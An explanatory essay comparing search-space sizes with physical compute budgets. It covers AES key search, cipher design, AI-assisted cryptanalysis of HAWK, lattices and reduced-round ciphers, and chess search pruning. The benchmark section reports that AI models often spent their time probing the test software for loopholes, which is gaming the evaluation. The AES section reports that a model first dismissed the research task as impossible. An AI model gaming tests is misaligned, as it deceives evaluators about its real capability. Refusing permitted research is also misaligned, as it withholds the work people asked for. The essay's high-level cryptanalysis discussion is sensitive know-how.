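# Which strategically important search problems resemble unstructured key search

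## What does the size of a search space measure, and how much can physics search?

In computer science, a search problem consists of a set of candidates and a way to check whether a given candidate works. For a codebreaker, the candidates are secret keys, and the check is to decrypt an intercepted message with a key and see whether the result is readable. For a chemist looking for a drug, the candidates are molecules and the checks are laboratory tests. Mathematicians and programmers search among strings of symbols for a valid proof or a working program. In chess and Go, the candidates are legal moves, and the result of the game is a slow and rather noisy check.

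Each of these fields has more candidates than any physical computer could try. Yet chemists find drugs and mathematicians find proofs, while nobody has recovered a properly chosen modern key by searching through the possible keys. The number of candidates therefore can't fully explain why a search is hard. Difficulty also depends heavily on whether the search contains regularities that a good solver can use, or resembles key search, where a wrong guess rules out one key and gives no other information about the right one.

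The question matters most for strategically important problems, those whose solution would change economic, scientific or military capability. A way to recover keys of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher, would expose bank transfers and government files. A dependable way to find new drugs, enzymes or catalysts would transform whole industries. Chess and Go are the best-documented cases of a solver handling a huge search space, because researchers have measured machine play in them so thoroughly, though neither game is strategically important in this sense. The answer also matters for estimating how much a mind far more capable than any human's could achieve.

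### Candidates, checks and a guessing game

The nominal size of a problem, written N, is the number of candidates it allows on paper. Because N can be unwieldy, people often give its base-2 logarithm, in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand. Exhaustive search tries candidates one after another with no guide to which is likelier.

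Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and another tries to guess it. The search space has N = 1,000 candidates, or about 10 bits. If the only replies are "yes" and "no", each "no" rules out only the number guessed. The guesser has to try the numbers one by one, which takes 500.5 guesses on average and 1,000 at worst. If the replies are "higher", "lower" and "correct", the guesser can start at 500 and keep guessing the middle of the remaining range. This takes about nine guesses on average and ten at worst.

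The nominal size was the same in both games, but the effective search size, which is the number of candidates a given solver evaluates before it succeeds, fell from about 500 to about 9. The order of the numbers, together with replies based on it, is an example of exploitable structure, which is any regularity that lets a solver rule out or rank candidates it has not tried.

A heuristic is a rule for ranking or discarding candidates that usually helps but, unlike halving, comes with no guarantee. In the yes-or-no game, a guesser who suspects that people avoid round numbers might leave the multiples of ten until last. If the other player does avoid them, the average drops to 450.5 guesses. If the other player foresaw the trick and picked 500, the rule adds hundreds of guesses.

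A search can also be easier than its nominal size suggests when many candidates are acceptable. If M of the N candidates are acceptable, blind trial in random order takes (N + 1)/(M + 1) guesses on average to find one. If any of 100 secret numbers out of 1,000 wins the yes-or-no game, the average is 1,001/101, or about 9.9 guesses, which is nearly as few as with "higher" and "lower" replies.

Codebreakers call exhaustive search "key exhaustion". *Data Encryption Standard*, a history from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that the attacker must on average try half of all the keys. DES had 56-bit keys, about 7.2 × 10^16 of them. *Commerce Secretary Announces New Standard for Global Information Security*, NIST's 2001 announcement of AES, reports that by the late 1990s specialised machines could recover a DES key in a few hours. Exhaustive search therefore works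 on some spaces that look enormous, which raises the question of how large a space it can cover.

### Three physical budgets

A physical budget is the number of elementary operations that a given amount of energy, matter and time permits. The smallest of the three budgets here is the number of operations people already perform. Bitcoin mining is an exhaustive search on an industrial scale. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random, and miners apply one to input after input until an output falls below a target number.

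In *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, Lopp explains that the number of those hashes is inferred from the network's difficulty setting, since nobody counts them directly. Multiplying the difficulty by 4,295,032,833 (roughly 2^32) gives the expected number of hashes needed to find one block of transactions, and dividing that by the time taken gives a rate. Over short periods, the estimate depends mostly on luck. For the same moment, Lopp got 4,470 exahashes (10^18 hashes each) per second from the latest block alone and 375 from the latest five.

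*Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (BTC Mining Markets, 2026) gives Bitcoin's public mining difficulty as 145.09 trillion from 27 November 2026, which implies 1,038.6 exahashes a second at the intended pace of one block every ten minutes. *Exahash, Zettahash, Yottahash* (Cook, 2026) rounds the worldwide rate to 10^21 hashes a second. A year at the November rate comes to 3.3 × 10^28 hashes. The rate varies, since miners switch machines off when the price of Bitcoin falls. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports about 1,066, 1,004 and 940 exahashes a second for the first three quarters of 2026. A year at any of those rates comes to between 3.0 and 3.4 × 10^28 hashes.

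A more generous budget asks what the world's energy could buy if computers ran as efficiently as thermodynamics lets an ordinary machine run. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature T releases at least

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, as *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) gives it. Experiments bear the figure out. Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, measured the heat from erasing tiny magnetic islands and found it consistent with the limit, within two standard deviations. World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Dividing one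 by the other gives roughly 2 × 10^41 bit erasures a year.

The figure of 2 × 10^41 is best read as the limit for an ideal conventional machine at room temperature. Today's computers use about a billion times more energy per bit than Landauer's minimum, so the same energy would allow them only roughly 2 × 10^32 erasures. The minimum applies only to erasure, however. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved electric charge without erasing any information and dissipated much less than $k_B T \ln 2$. Reversible computing is based on the same idea. The minimum is also proportional to temperature, so a very cold machine could perform more erasures per joule, not counting the energy needed to cool it.

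The largest budget belongs to the universe. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, starts from the Margolus-Levitin theorem, by which a system with average energy E above its lowest state can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations a second, $\hbar$ being Planck's reduced constant. Matter of density $\rho$ within the observable universe holds energy of about $\rho c^2 \times c^3 t^3$, where c is the speed of light and t the age of the universe. Divide by $\hbar$ for a rate, multiply by t for a total, and the result is

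$$\#\text{ops} \approx \rho c^5 t^4 / \hbar.$$

With a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years, the formula gives about 10^120 operations. Lloyd omits factors such as 2π. A second form of the formula, the square of the universe's age in units of the Planck time, gives a result about a hundred times higher for the same age, so only the rough exponent is reliable. Most of these "operations" would be particles moving and colliding. By Lloyd's deliberately high estimate, all the computers ever built had performed about 2 × 10^31 operations by the early 2000s.

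### The sizes beside the budgets

The key counts in the table follow from the key lengths. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) gives the best figure for chess positions. The usual number for chess games is a 1950 estimate by Claude Shannon. Chemists usually quote 10^60 for drug-like molecules, though their estimates differ by tens of orders of magnitude. The protein count is 20^100, for chains of 100 links that can each be any of 20 amino acids. The last row counts proofs and programs together, as texts 1,000 characters long.

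| Quantity | Number | Bits | Source or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES keys | 7.2 × 10^16 | 56 | NIST |
| Budget: Bitcoin hashes in a year | 3.3 × 10^28 | 95 | Rate from BTC Mining Markets |
| AES-128 keys | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 | NIST |
| Budget: room-temperature bit erasures on a year of world energy | 2 × 10^41 | 137 | *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*; Energy Institute |
| Legal chess positions | 4.8 × 10^44 | 148 | Tromp |
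| Drug-like molecules | about 10^60 | 199 | Customary estimate |
| AES-256 keys | 1.1 × 10^77 | 256 | NIST |
| Budget: operations in the history of the universe | about 10^120 | 399 | Lloyd |
| Chess games | about 10^120 | 399 | Shannon's estimate |
| Proteins of 100 residues | 1.3 × 10^130 | 432 | 20^100 |
| Legal Go positions | 2.1 × 10^170 | 566 | Exact computer count |
| Proofs or programs of 1,000 keyboard characters | about 5 × 10^1977 | 6,570 | 95^1000 |

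If one hash counted as one key trial, the whole Bitcoin network would need about ten billion years to try every AES-128 key, and five billion on average to find the right one. In 2001, NIST described a hypothetical machine that could recover a DES key in one second but would take 149 trillion years for AES-128. The Bitcoin network of 2026 is some 14,000 times faster than that machine.

The Landauer budget is about 600 times the number of AES-128 keys, but a conventional circuit performs thousands of bit operations to test each key, so a year of the world's energy would not be enough to test them all, even at the ideal limit. This shortfall depends on energy supply and conventional hardware, and the laws of physics allow far more computation. The one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" in Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, at an apparent temperature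 of a billion degrees. At one operation per key, it would search all AES-128 keys in less than a trillionth of a second.

Trying every AES-256 key would take the same laptop about 7 × 10^18 years. Erasing one bit per key at room temperature would take about 3 × 10^56 joules, the energy in the mass of nearly two billion Suns. Lloyd's total operation count for the universe is still about 10^43 times the number of AES-256 keys, so at one operation per key, a minute fraction of the universe's matter would be enough to try them all. About 700,000 tonnes of ultimate laptops could do it in ten billion years.

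### The smaller space that nobody searches

Chess has about 1.4 million times as many positions as AES-128 has keys. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s and now play far better than them, while examining only a tiny fraction of those positions. Nobody has searched the AES-128 key space or found a way to avoid searching it.

A post on Lichess, a free chess server, about enumerating chess positions describes a position as a password of 64 letters, one per square, with 13 possible letters for the twelve kinds of piece and the empty square. Two white kings can never stand on the board together, so a search that fills in the squares one at a time can stop at the second white king and skip every position that would have continued from there. As far as anyone knows, checking partial guesses doesn't help in this way with an AES key. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right decrypts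 a message into the same kind of gibberish as a key chosen at random.

The comparison is a little unfair to the codebreaker. A chess program plays well if it chooses better moves than its opponent, and any of several moves may be good enough. Nobody has solved chess, which would mean proving the result under perfect play. The codebreaker must find the exact key and has no equivalent of playing well. Still, the comparison shows that difficulty does not follow from N alone, since chess has the larger N and programs play it well, while AES-128 remains unbroken.

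AES remains unbroken despite efforts to break it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model improved the best attack on a weakened AES-128, with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack requires the defender to encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) sees no threat to AES in this result and considers the model's failure to find a stronger attack perhaps more significant. Quantum computers don't threaten AES-128 either, as Valsorda argues in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*.

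However, a search can have shortcuts even when its target is a key. The same Anthropic project found an unnoticed symmetry in HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, even though the number of possible keys stayed the same.

### Why the rows of the table count different things

The nominal size of a search space can depend on how its members are described. In the discussion under Tromp's post, the programmer Peter Österlund remarks that the number of chess positions "is not actually well-defined". Allowing thirteen options on each of 64 squares gives about 2 × 10^71 arrangements, and requiring exactly one king per side reduces this to 1.5 × 10^68. Tromp's project narrowed the encoding to a set of 8.7 × 10^45 that certainly contains every legal position, then sampled two million members and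 found about 5.5 per cent of them legal. This gives an estimate of 4.8 × 10^44, with an error of under one per cent. The estimate is smaller than the first count by a factor of 4 × 10^26, although the rules of chess did not change. The count of 128-bit AES keys cannot be reduced in this way, because every 128-bit string is a valid key.

The number of positions also differs from the number of games, because a game is a path through positions and many paths cross the same position. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions but 255,168 distinct games. It can be solved by judging each position once, without listing the games. The same method for chess would replace 10^120 games with roughly 10^44 positions. Shannon's 10^120 for chess games matches Lloyd's 10^120 only by coincidence.

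The row for programs overstates the number of distinct things to try. Nearly all sequences of 1,000 characters are gibberish that a computer would reject at once, and those that do run include astronomical numbers of programs that behave identically, differing perhaps only in a variable's name. The row also doesn't show how many programs would do the job. Many different programs can sort a list, whereas normally only one AES key is correct.

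Such lists often include quantum chemistry because describing the joint state of n two-level particles exactly takes up to 2^n numbers. For a few hundred particles, this exceeds every budget in the table. But 2^n is the dimension of the space containing a single state, so it measures how long a complete description can be, not how many candidates there are to search. It also doesn't establish whether a chemist needs a complete description.

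Finally, the budgets count operations, but a single check can take anywhere from a few thousand operations to years of work. A chip tests a key in well under a microsecond, whereas a drug candidate must be synthesized before anyone can test it on cells, and later on patients. A laboratory that can make and test a thousand molecules a year would need a thousand years to search a list of one million candidates exhaustively, even though that search space is only about 20 bits.

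## What makes a search unstructured, and do real ciphers and hashes qualify?

In the black-box model of search, exactly one of N candidates is correct, and the solver can learn about them only by submitting them one at a time to a box that returns "yes" for the correct one and "no" for the rest. No strategy beats trying the candidates one by one. The probability of success after t trials is at most t/N, however capable the solver is and however long it thinks between trials.

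### The black-box bound

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that the correct candidate is equally likely to be any of the N, and that the solver follows a fixed rule for choosing each guess in light of the replies so far. Until the solver succeeds, every reply is "no", so the replies never give the rule anything to react to. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore write down its first t guesses in advance. The solver succeeds within t trials only if the correct candidate is on that list. The list has at most t different entries, and each is the right one with probability 1/N, so

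$$\Pr[\text{success within } t \text{ trials}] \le t/N.$$

A solver that never repeats a guess reaches t/N exactly. Randomizing doesn't help, because a randomized solver in effect picks one of many fixed rules at random, and none of those rules beats t/N.

The proof holds however much computation is done between trials. If the Bitcoin network tested one AES-128 key for every hash it computes, it would have about a one in ten billion chance of finding the key in a year. A far cleverer machine making the same number of trials would have the same chance. Quantum computers are an exception. Grover's algorithm finds the correct candidate with about √N evaluations, and no quantum method can do better in this model.

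The bound depends on two assumptions. The first is that all candidates are equally likely. People choose "123456" as a password far more often than any particular random string, so an attacker who tries popular passwords first does much better than t/N. This strategy doesn't help against a properly generated key, which is equally likely to be any of the candidates.

The other assumption is that the replies are the solver's only source of information, and for real ciphers this is false. The AES algorithm is public, so an attacker can study every step. Attackers also often know part of a message along with its encrypted form. One known 128-bit block fits the correct AES-128 key and, on average, about one wrong key, and a second block almost always rules the wrong one out. The attacker then has enough information to determine the key, and the t/N bound doesn't show that computing it must take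 long. AES is safe only if studying the algorithm doesn't reveal a method much better than trying keys one by one.

### How designers imitate a black box

If a badly designed cipher gave a nearly correct result for a nearly correct key, an attacker could find the key one bit at a time. They could start with any key, flip its first bit, keep the change if the output moved closer to the real encrypted message, and then go on to the second bit. Finding a 128-bit key this way would take 129 trials, whereas exhaustive search takes 2^127 on average.

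Designers prevent this by making a nearly correct key look no better than any other wrong key. Changing one bit of the key should change each output bit with probability one half, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. Encrypting a known 128-bit block with any wrong key, however close, then gives a result that matches the true ciphertext in about 64 bits, give or take six or so.

AES achieves this by repeating a simple round. It arranges a block of 16 bytes in a four-by-four grid. In each round it replaces every byte with another from a fixed table, shifts the rows sideways, mixes the four bytes in each column (except in the last round) and combines the result with material from the key. A change to one byte spreads to four bytes after one round and to all 16 after two. The table matters as much as the mixing, because without it every output bit would be a sum of input and key bits,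 and an attacker could recover the key by solving a system of linear equations on a laptop.

Hash functions usually have no secret key, but their designers have much the same aim. If a hash with a 256-bit output behaves like a random function, finding a preimage, meaning an input that produces a given output, takes about 2^256 trials. Finding any two inputs with the same output takes only about 2^128, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of outputs. This saving applies to every hash function, however well designed. Aumasson, a designer of the BLAKE family of hash functions, uses BLAKE3 to illustrate how designers avoid adding other shortcuts. BLAKE3 is a long sequence of three operations: XOR (comparing two strings bit by bit), addition and rotation. Algebra that simplifies either XOR or addition fails when it reaches the other.

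Cryptanalysts measure the effect of repetition by attacking versions of a cipher with fewer rounds. The full AES-128 has ten. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) reports that the best published attacks take about 2^16 operations against five rounds of AES, 2^40 against six and 2^100 against seven. Plenty of exploitable structure therefore remains after five rounds, but much less after seven.

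It is a conjecture that no method recovers an AES-128 key much faster than trying keys. Nobody has proved that the cipher's ten rounds are enough to ensure this, but many people have looked for a faster method and failed. SHA-256 and BLAKE3 each need a separate conjecture. Cryptographers do prove theorems about larger systems built from ciphers and hashes, but these theorems typically assume that the underlying cipher or hash behaves like a random function.

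### Mathematics and muddle

AES is a symmetric cipher, in which sender and receiver share the same key. Public-key schemes have a harder task, because anyone must be able to encrypt a message with a published key, while only the owner of the matching secret key can decrypt it. This requires a calculation that is easy to do but hard to undo unless you know the secret. Scrambling alone doesn't provide this. RSA gets it from multiplying two large primes, other schemes from adding points on an elliptic curve, and many newer ones from lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

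Attackers can use the same mathematics. A typical elliptic-curve key has about 2^256 possible values, but a method from the 1970s finds it in about 2^128 steps. It works because points on the curve can be added, so a solver can compute a long sequence of sums until one repeats, and the repeat reveals the key. A 3,072-bit RSA key is only about as strong, because the best published factoring methods are far faster than trying primes. Designers use longer keys to compensate for known shortcuts, but this doesn't protect against shortcuts discovered later.

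*Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) quotes the mathematician Ian Cassels's description of cryptography as "a mixture of mathematics and muddle". Cook says that AES and SHA-256 are mostly muddle, and that few people expect a mathematical discovery to threaten them. RSA and elliptic curves have a lot of structure that a discovery might exploit, and Cook sees no reason why lattices should be immune.

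Aumasson makes the case for symmetric designs at more length, and quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares designing a cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. Aumasson argues that nearly all attacks on symmetric designs are variations on differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker makes a chosen change to the input and looks for a change in the output that appears more often than expected by chance. Researchers have already studied these attacks extensively, and part of the work requires experiments, which reasoning can't replace. Aumasson concludes that large language models (LLMs) won't break any established scheme.

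If this account is right, a sudden increase in mathematical ability should produce shortcuts for breaking public-key schemes first and have little effect on established symmetric ones. AI models began doing research-level cryptanalysis in 2026, which allows us to test this prediction.

### The symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard to withstand large quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic curves. Its secret key is a tidy set of directions for moving around a lattice. The public key gives the lengths and angles of a scrambled set of directions for the same lattice. Scrambling is easy, and HAWK's security depends on it being hard to recover a tidy set from a scrambled one.

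The best attack until July 2026 used few of the lattice's special features. It repeatedly searched for the shortest vector in blocks of the lattice. Each search takes about 2^(0.292β) operations for a block of β dimensions, so reducing β cuts the number of operations exponentially. *HAWK* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) had shown that knowing one extra symmetry of the lattice (a way of mapping it onto itself beyond the obvious ones) could let an attacker reduce β and halve the number of bits of security. It did not provide a symmetry that an attacker could use.

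Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain that HAWK builds its numbers from a root of unity, ζ, a complex number that gives 1 when raised to a certain power. Earlier attacks of this type had used only complex conjugation, the mirror symmetry of the complex numbers. The new attack replaces ζ with −ζ. Let B be the secret key and τ(B) the same key after the replacement. The attacker wants the matrix

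$$V = B^{-1}\tau(B).$$

Computing V directly would require B, but V is also one of the shortest vectors in a second lattice, which anyone can construct from the public key and which has half as many dimensions as the original lattice. Finding its shortest vectors requires searches in only n/2 + 1 dimensions, where n is the number in HAWK's name (256, 512 or 1024). From V, the attacker can compute a key that signs just as well as the original key.

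The table gives the costs from Straznickas and Weis. Each cell shows the old figure and then the new one.

| Version | Dimensions searched | Operations for one search | Total for a key, in logic gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | not given |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

Anthropic's announcement gave the old figure for HAWK-256 as 2^64, while the paper gives 2^62. The paper's HAWK-256 figures cover a single search, and a full attack involves more than one. The new totals for the larger versions are upper limits. Using the looser estimates that HAWK's designers prefer, Straznickas and Weis get about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024.

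HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers published as a challenge. Straznickas and Weis recovered two of its keys, each within a few hours on a 96-core server. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and the computation needed still grows exponentially with n.

According to Anthropic, the attack took only 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised the model on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Experts had already been reviewing HAWK for two years. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public.

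*Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey et al., 2026) describes what may be an even faster attack, a method for ordinary computers whose running time grows only polynomially with n. It depends on four unproved assumptions from number theory. If they hold, HAWK's enormous key space offers little protection at any size.

### The lattice papers of November

HAWK was only a candidate, but NIST has already standardized ML-KEM, a lattice scheme that now protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with computer-checked proofs, based on work by an internal version of Claude. One contains a new quantum attack on the family of lattices that ML-KEM uses.

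*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that lattice schemes use either generic lattices or structured ones, whose extra algebraic properties make a scheme more efficient. Practical attacks had essentially ignored this structure, so cryptographers treated the two kinds as equally hard to break. A new attack exploits the structure and makes extremely large structured lattices easier to break than generic ones.

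The number of operations the attack needs grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. This is much slower than exponential growth, but the attack is still infeasible at the sizes in actual use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. In ML-KEM, n is 256, so n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64, and nearly all of the estimate comes from factors that the growth formula leaves out. The panel expects improved versions of the attack but doesn't know whether any will beat the older methods on the real standards.

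The same research project also tested lattices without the extra structure. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes of either kind. Some of the other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The project is close to a controlled comparison, since the same model worked on two closely related problems and made progress only on the one with more structure. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices as a result.

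### Weaknesses that nobody will describe

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies didn't name the affected systems. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but called for faster upgrades. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), a cryptographer called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

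On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in programming errors, and are unrelated to the November lattice papers. They are withholding their methods and moving their own systems to post-quantum schemes by mid-2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

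The weaknesses the models found probably lie in older public-key schemes. This is an inference, but it fits both Cook's account and the recommended remedy, which is to switch to post-quantum standards such as ML-KEM. Those standards replace RSA and elliptic curves but not AES, so switching to them would not fix a flaw in AES. The companies also say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Nobody outside the small group who know the details can say how much easier the discoveries make an attack.

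A week earlier, Cook had considered whether AI laboratories might be hiding such a result, and gave a reason for doubt. Cook argued that an attack takes a new idea, whereas proving a theorem that mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't break any encryption. The joint statement answers that doubt. It also makes Aumasson's prediction that LLMs won't break any established scheme, public-key or symmetric, look less safe than it did in July. The prediction may still hold, because a weakness can fall far short of a break.

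### What the models found in symmetric ciphers

The symmetric results are more modest, at least for complete ciphers. Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic announced the improved attack on seven rounds of AES-128. It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker stores a large table of intermediate results and then looks for matches. At one stage, the previous best version needed a separate lookup for each of 256 possible values of an unknown quantity. Claude Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker needs only one lookup. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other savings made up for that, and the overall gain is a factor of 200 to 800, depending on how one counts.

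The attack still requires 2^105 chosen messages and breaks only seven of the ten rounds. If the whole Bitcoin network of 2026 could encrypt one message in the time it takes to compute one hash, it would need about 1,200 years to encrypt them all.

The model first responded that improving on the known attacks was impossible and suggested switching to another cipher. A researcher replied with a few short messages insisting on original research, and the key idea came three days after the last one. This attack also cost about $100,000 to find. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct, because the attack is too large to test by running it.

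A result on LEA, a less famous cipher, is harder to dismiss. LEA is an international standard for low-power devices and has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages, which cuts the data by a factor of about 2^68, or 300 billion billion. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, so Anthropic could check it by recovering randomly chosen keys. The model also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, where published attacks had needed more than 2^70 pairs.

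Neither attack threatens the full cipher, but the LEA result weakens the argument that researchers have already searched for patterns like this. Thirteen rounds that seemed to scramble the data thoroughly contained a pattern that made the search easy, and nothing in the published literature had suggested it. The full cipher's security depends on its other 11 rounds.

These margins vary a good deal. The table shows some of the best published attacks on widely studied ciphers, as listed by Fluri and colleagues. The last column gives the key length minus the complexity of the attack, both in bits.

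| Cipher | Key length in bits | Rounds attacked | Operations | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 128 | 7 of 10 | 2^99 | 29 |
| ChaCha | 256 | 7 of 20 | 2^148.2 | 108 |
| Speck-32/64 | 64 | 14 of 22 | 2^60.6 | 3 |
| Simon-32/64 | 64 | 23 of 32 | 2^61.8 | 2 |
| Present-80 | 80 | 29 of 31 | 2^78.9 | 1 |

The attack on Present covers 29 of its 31 rounds, but it is barely twice as fast as trying every key and requires the encryption of nearly every possible message block. The attack on ChaCha covers seven of its 20 rounds. It takes far less work than trying every key but is still far beyond any computer. In all five cases, the published attacks stop before the last round.

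### A broader test

Anthropic chose which of its results to announce, so the announced results don't show how often its models fail. CryptanalysisBench, by Fluri and colleagues, gives a better idea. It gave five AI models the source code of 191 cryptographic schemes, mostly entrants in NIST's public competitions, while a separate program held the secret keys. To score, a model had to submit an attack that worked again on fresh keys without further help.

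The models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Many of these schemes are hash functions and symmetric ciphers that failed in competition, so a design isn't unstructured merely because its author meant it to be. The other 142 schemes had no known attack fast enough to count as practical in the benchmark. The best model, Claude Mythos 5, broke 36 per cent of their easiest weakened versions, 17 per cent of the hardest and 9 per cent of the full-strength schemes.

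Even that 9 per cent overstates the mathematical progress. Together, the five models broke 14 schemes at full strength: ten through programming errors in the supplied code, two through gaps in the specification, and only two through real flaws in the design. The test included AES and ChaCha, but no model broke either at full strength. When the models judged a scheme secure, most of them spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software.

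One of the two design flaws counts against the idea that scrambling protects symmetric ciphers. SpoC, a symmetric scheme that both encrypts messages and detects tampering, has a 128-bit key and a thorough core scrambling step. It normally scrambles its internal state before processing a message, but skips this when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who asks for the encryption of an empty message and of a one-block message can work out the entire internal state after a single scrambling. The scrambling uses no secret of its own, so the attacker can run it backwards to recover the key. Two models found this attack independently.

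Finding a SpoC key therefore takes two requests and a short calculation, although the nominal search size is 2^128. The weakness was in the overall construction, not in the permutation at its core, which was never broken. Aumasson's first reason for confidence in established symmetric schemes is that their overall construction is secure, often with a proof.

### What would count as proof

Failed attacks on a cipher can't prove that every future attack will fail. A proof that some family of ciphers resists every efficient attack would also settle the unsolved question of whether P equals NP, so cryptographers have to rely on conjectures. Some widely supported conjectures have turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, stated that any general method for solving 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.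 OpenAI has refuted it, and CIRG mentions that researchers have already used the refutation to attack structured lattices, with a small theoretical gain.

The refutation is much less of a threat to symmetric ciphers, even though anyone can also write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT puzzle. The puzzle for a single AES-128 encryption has thousands of variables, most of them recording intermediate steps, while the key has only 128 bits. A method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of variables can still take far longer than trying all 2^128 keys.

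## How do programs play chess well when the game tree cannot be searched?

Rejecting a bad move saves a chess program much more work than rejecting a wrong key saves a codebreaker. If a move loses the queen to an obvious reply, the program can drop it and every position that might have followed, possibly billions. The program can also stop searching long before the end of the game and estimate who is winning. Both savings depend on exploitable structure in chess.

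### Games and positions

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) estimates that there are about 10^120 possible chess games. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, and 1,000^40 is 10^120. Shannon added that a machine checking one game per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the correct figure is nearer 10^106 years.

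This estimate is for games of ordinary length. Labelle, in *The longest possible chess game*, calculates that a game can last up to 8,848.5 moves under current rules and that the number of possible games is between 10^29,241 and 10^34,082.

The number of positions is far smaller. Shannon roughly estimated it at 10^43, using a formula that places all 32 pieces on the board and so ignores captures and promotions. Tromp's estimate of 4.8 × 10^44 is much more careful, but it depends on giving every candidate position the same chance of being sampled. To do this, Tromp wrote a program that numbers all the candidates and can turn any number back into its position, then picked numbers at random. For each sampled position, software either found a sequence of legal moves from the start of the game or proved that there was none.

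Most of these positions would look absurd to a chess player. The programmer Richard Delorme noticed that the samples were full of extra rooks and knights, which players could get only by repeatedly promoting pawns to pieces weaker than a queen.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and a program can score the nine resulting positions, with higher scores better for White.

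| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +1 | +6 | +7 | +1 |
| C | +8 | +2 | +9 | +2 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth the minimum of its row. White should choose the move with the highest minimum, which is A. This method is called minimax. In a deeper tree, the program alternates between taking the minimum and the maximum as it works back to the current position.

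Alpha-beta pruning finds the same answer with less work. The first row shows that White can get +3. The first reply to B scores +1, so B is worth at most +1, and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C doesn't rule C out, but the second shows that C is worth at most +2, so the program skips the third. The program scores six positions instead of nine.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. It would have needed only five scores if it had looked at Black's best reply to C before the other replies to C, and all nine if it had tried White's moves in the order B, C, A.

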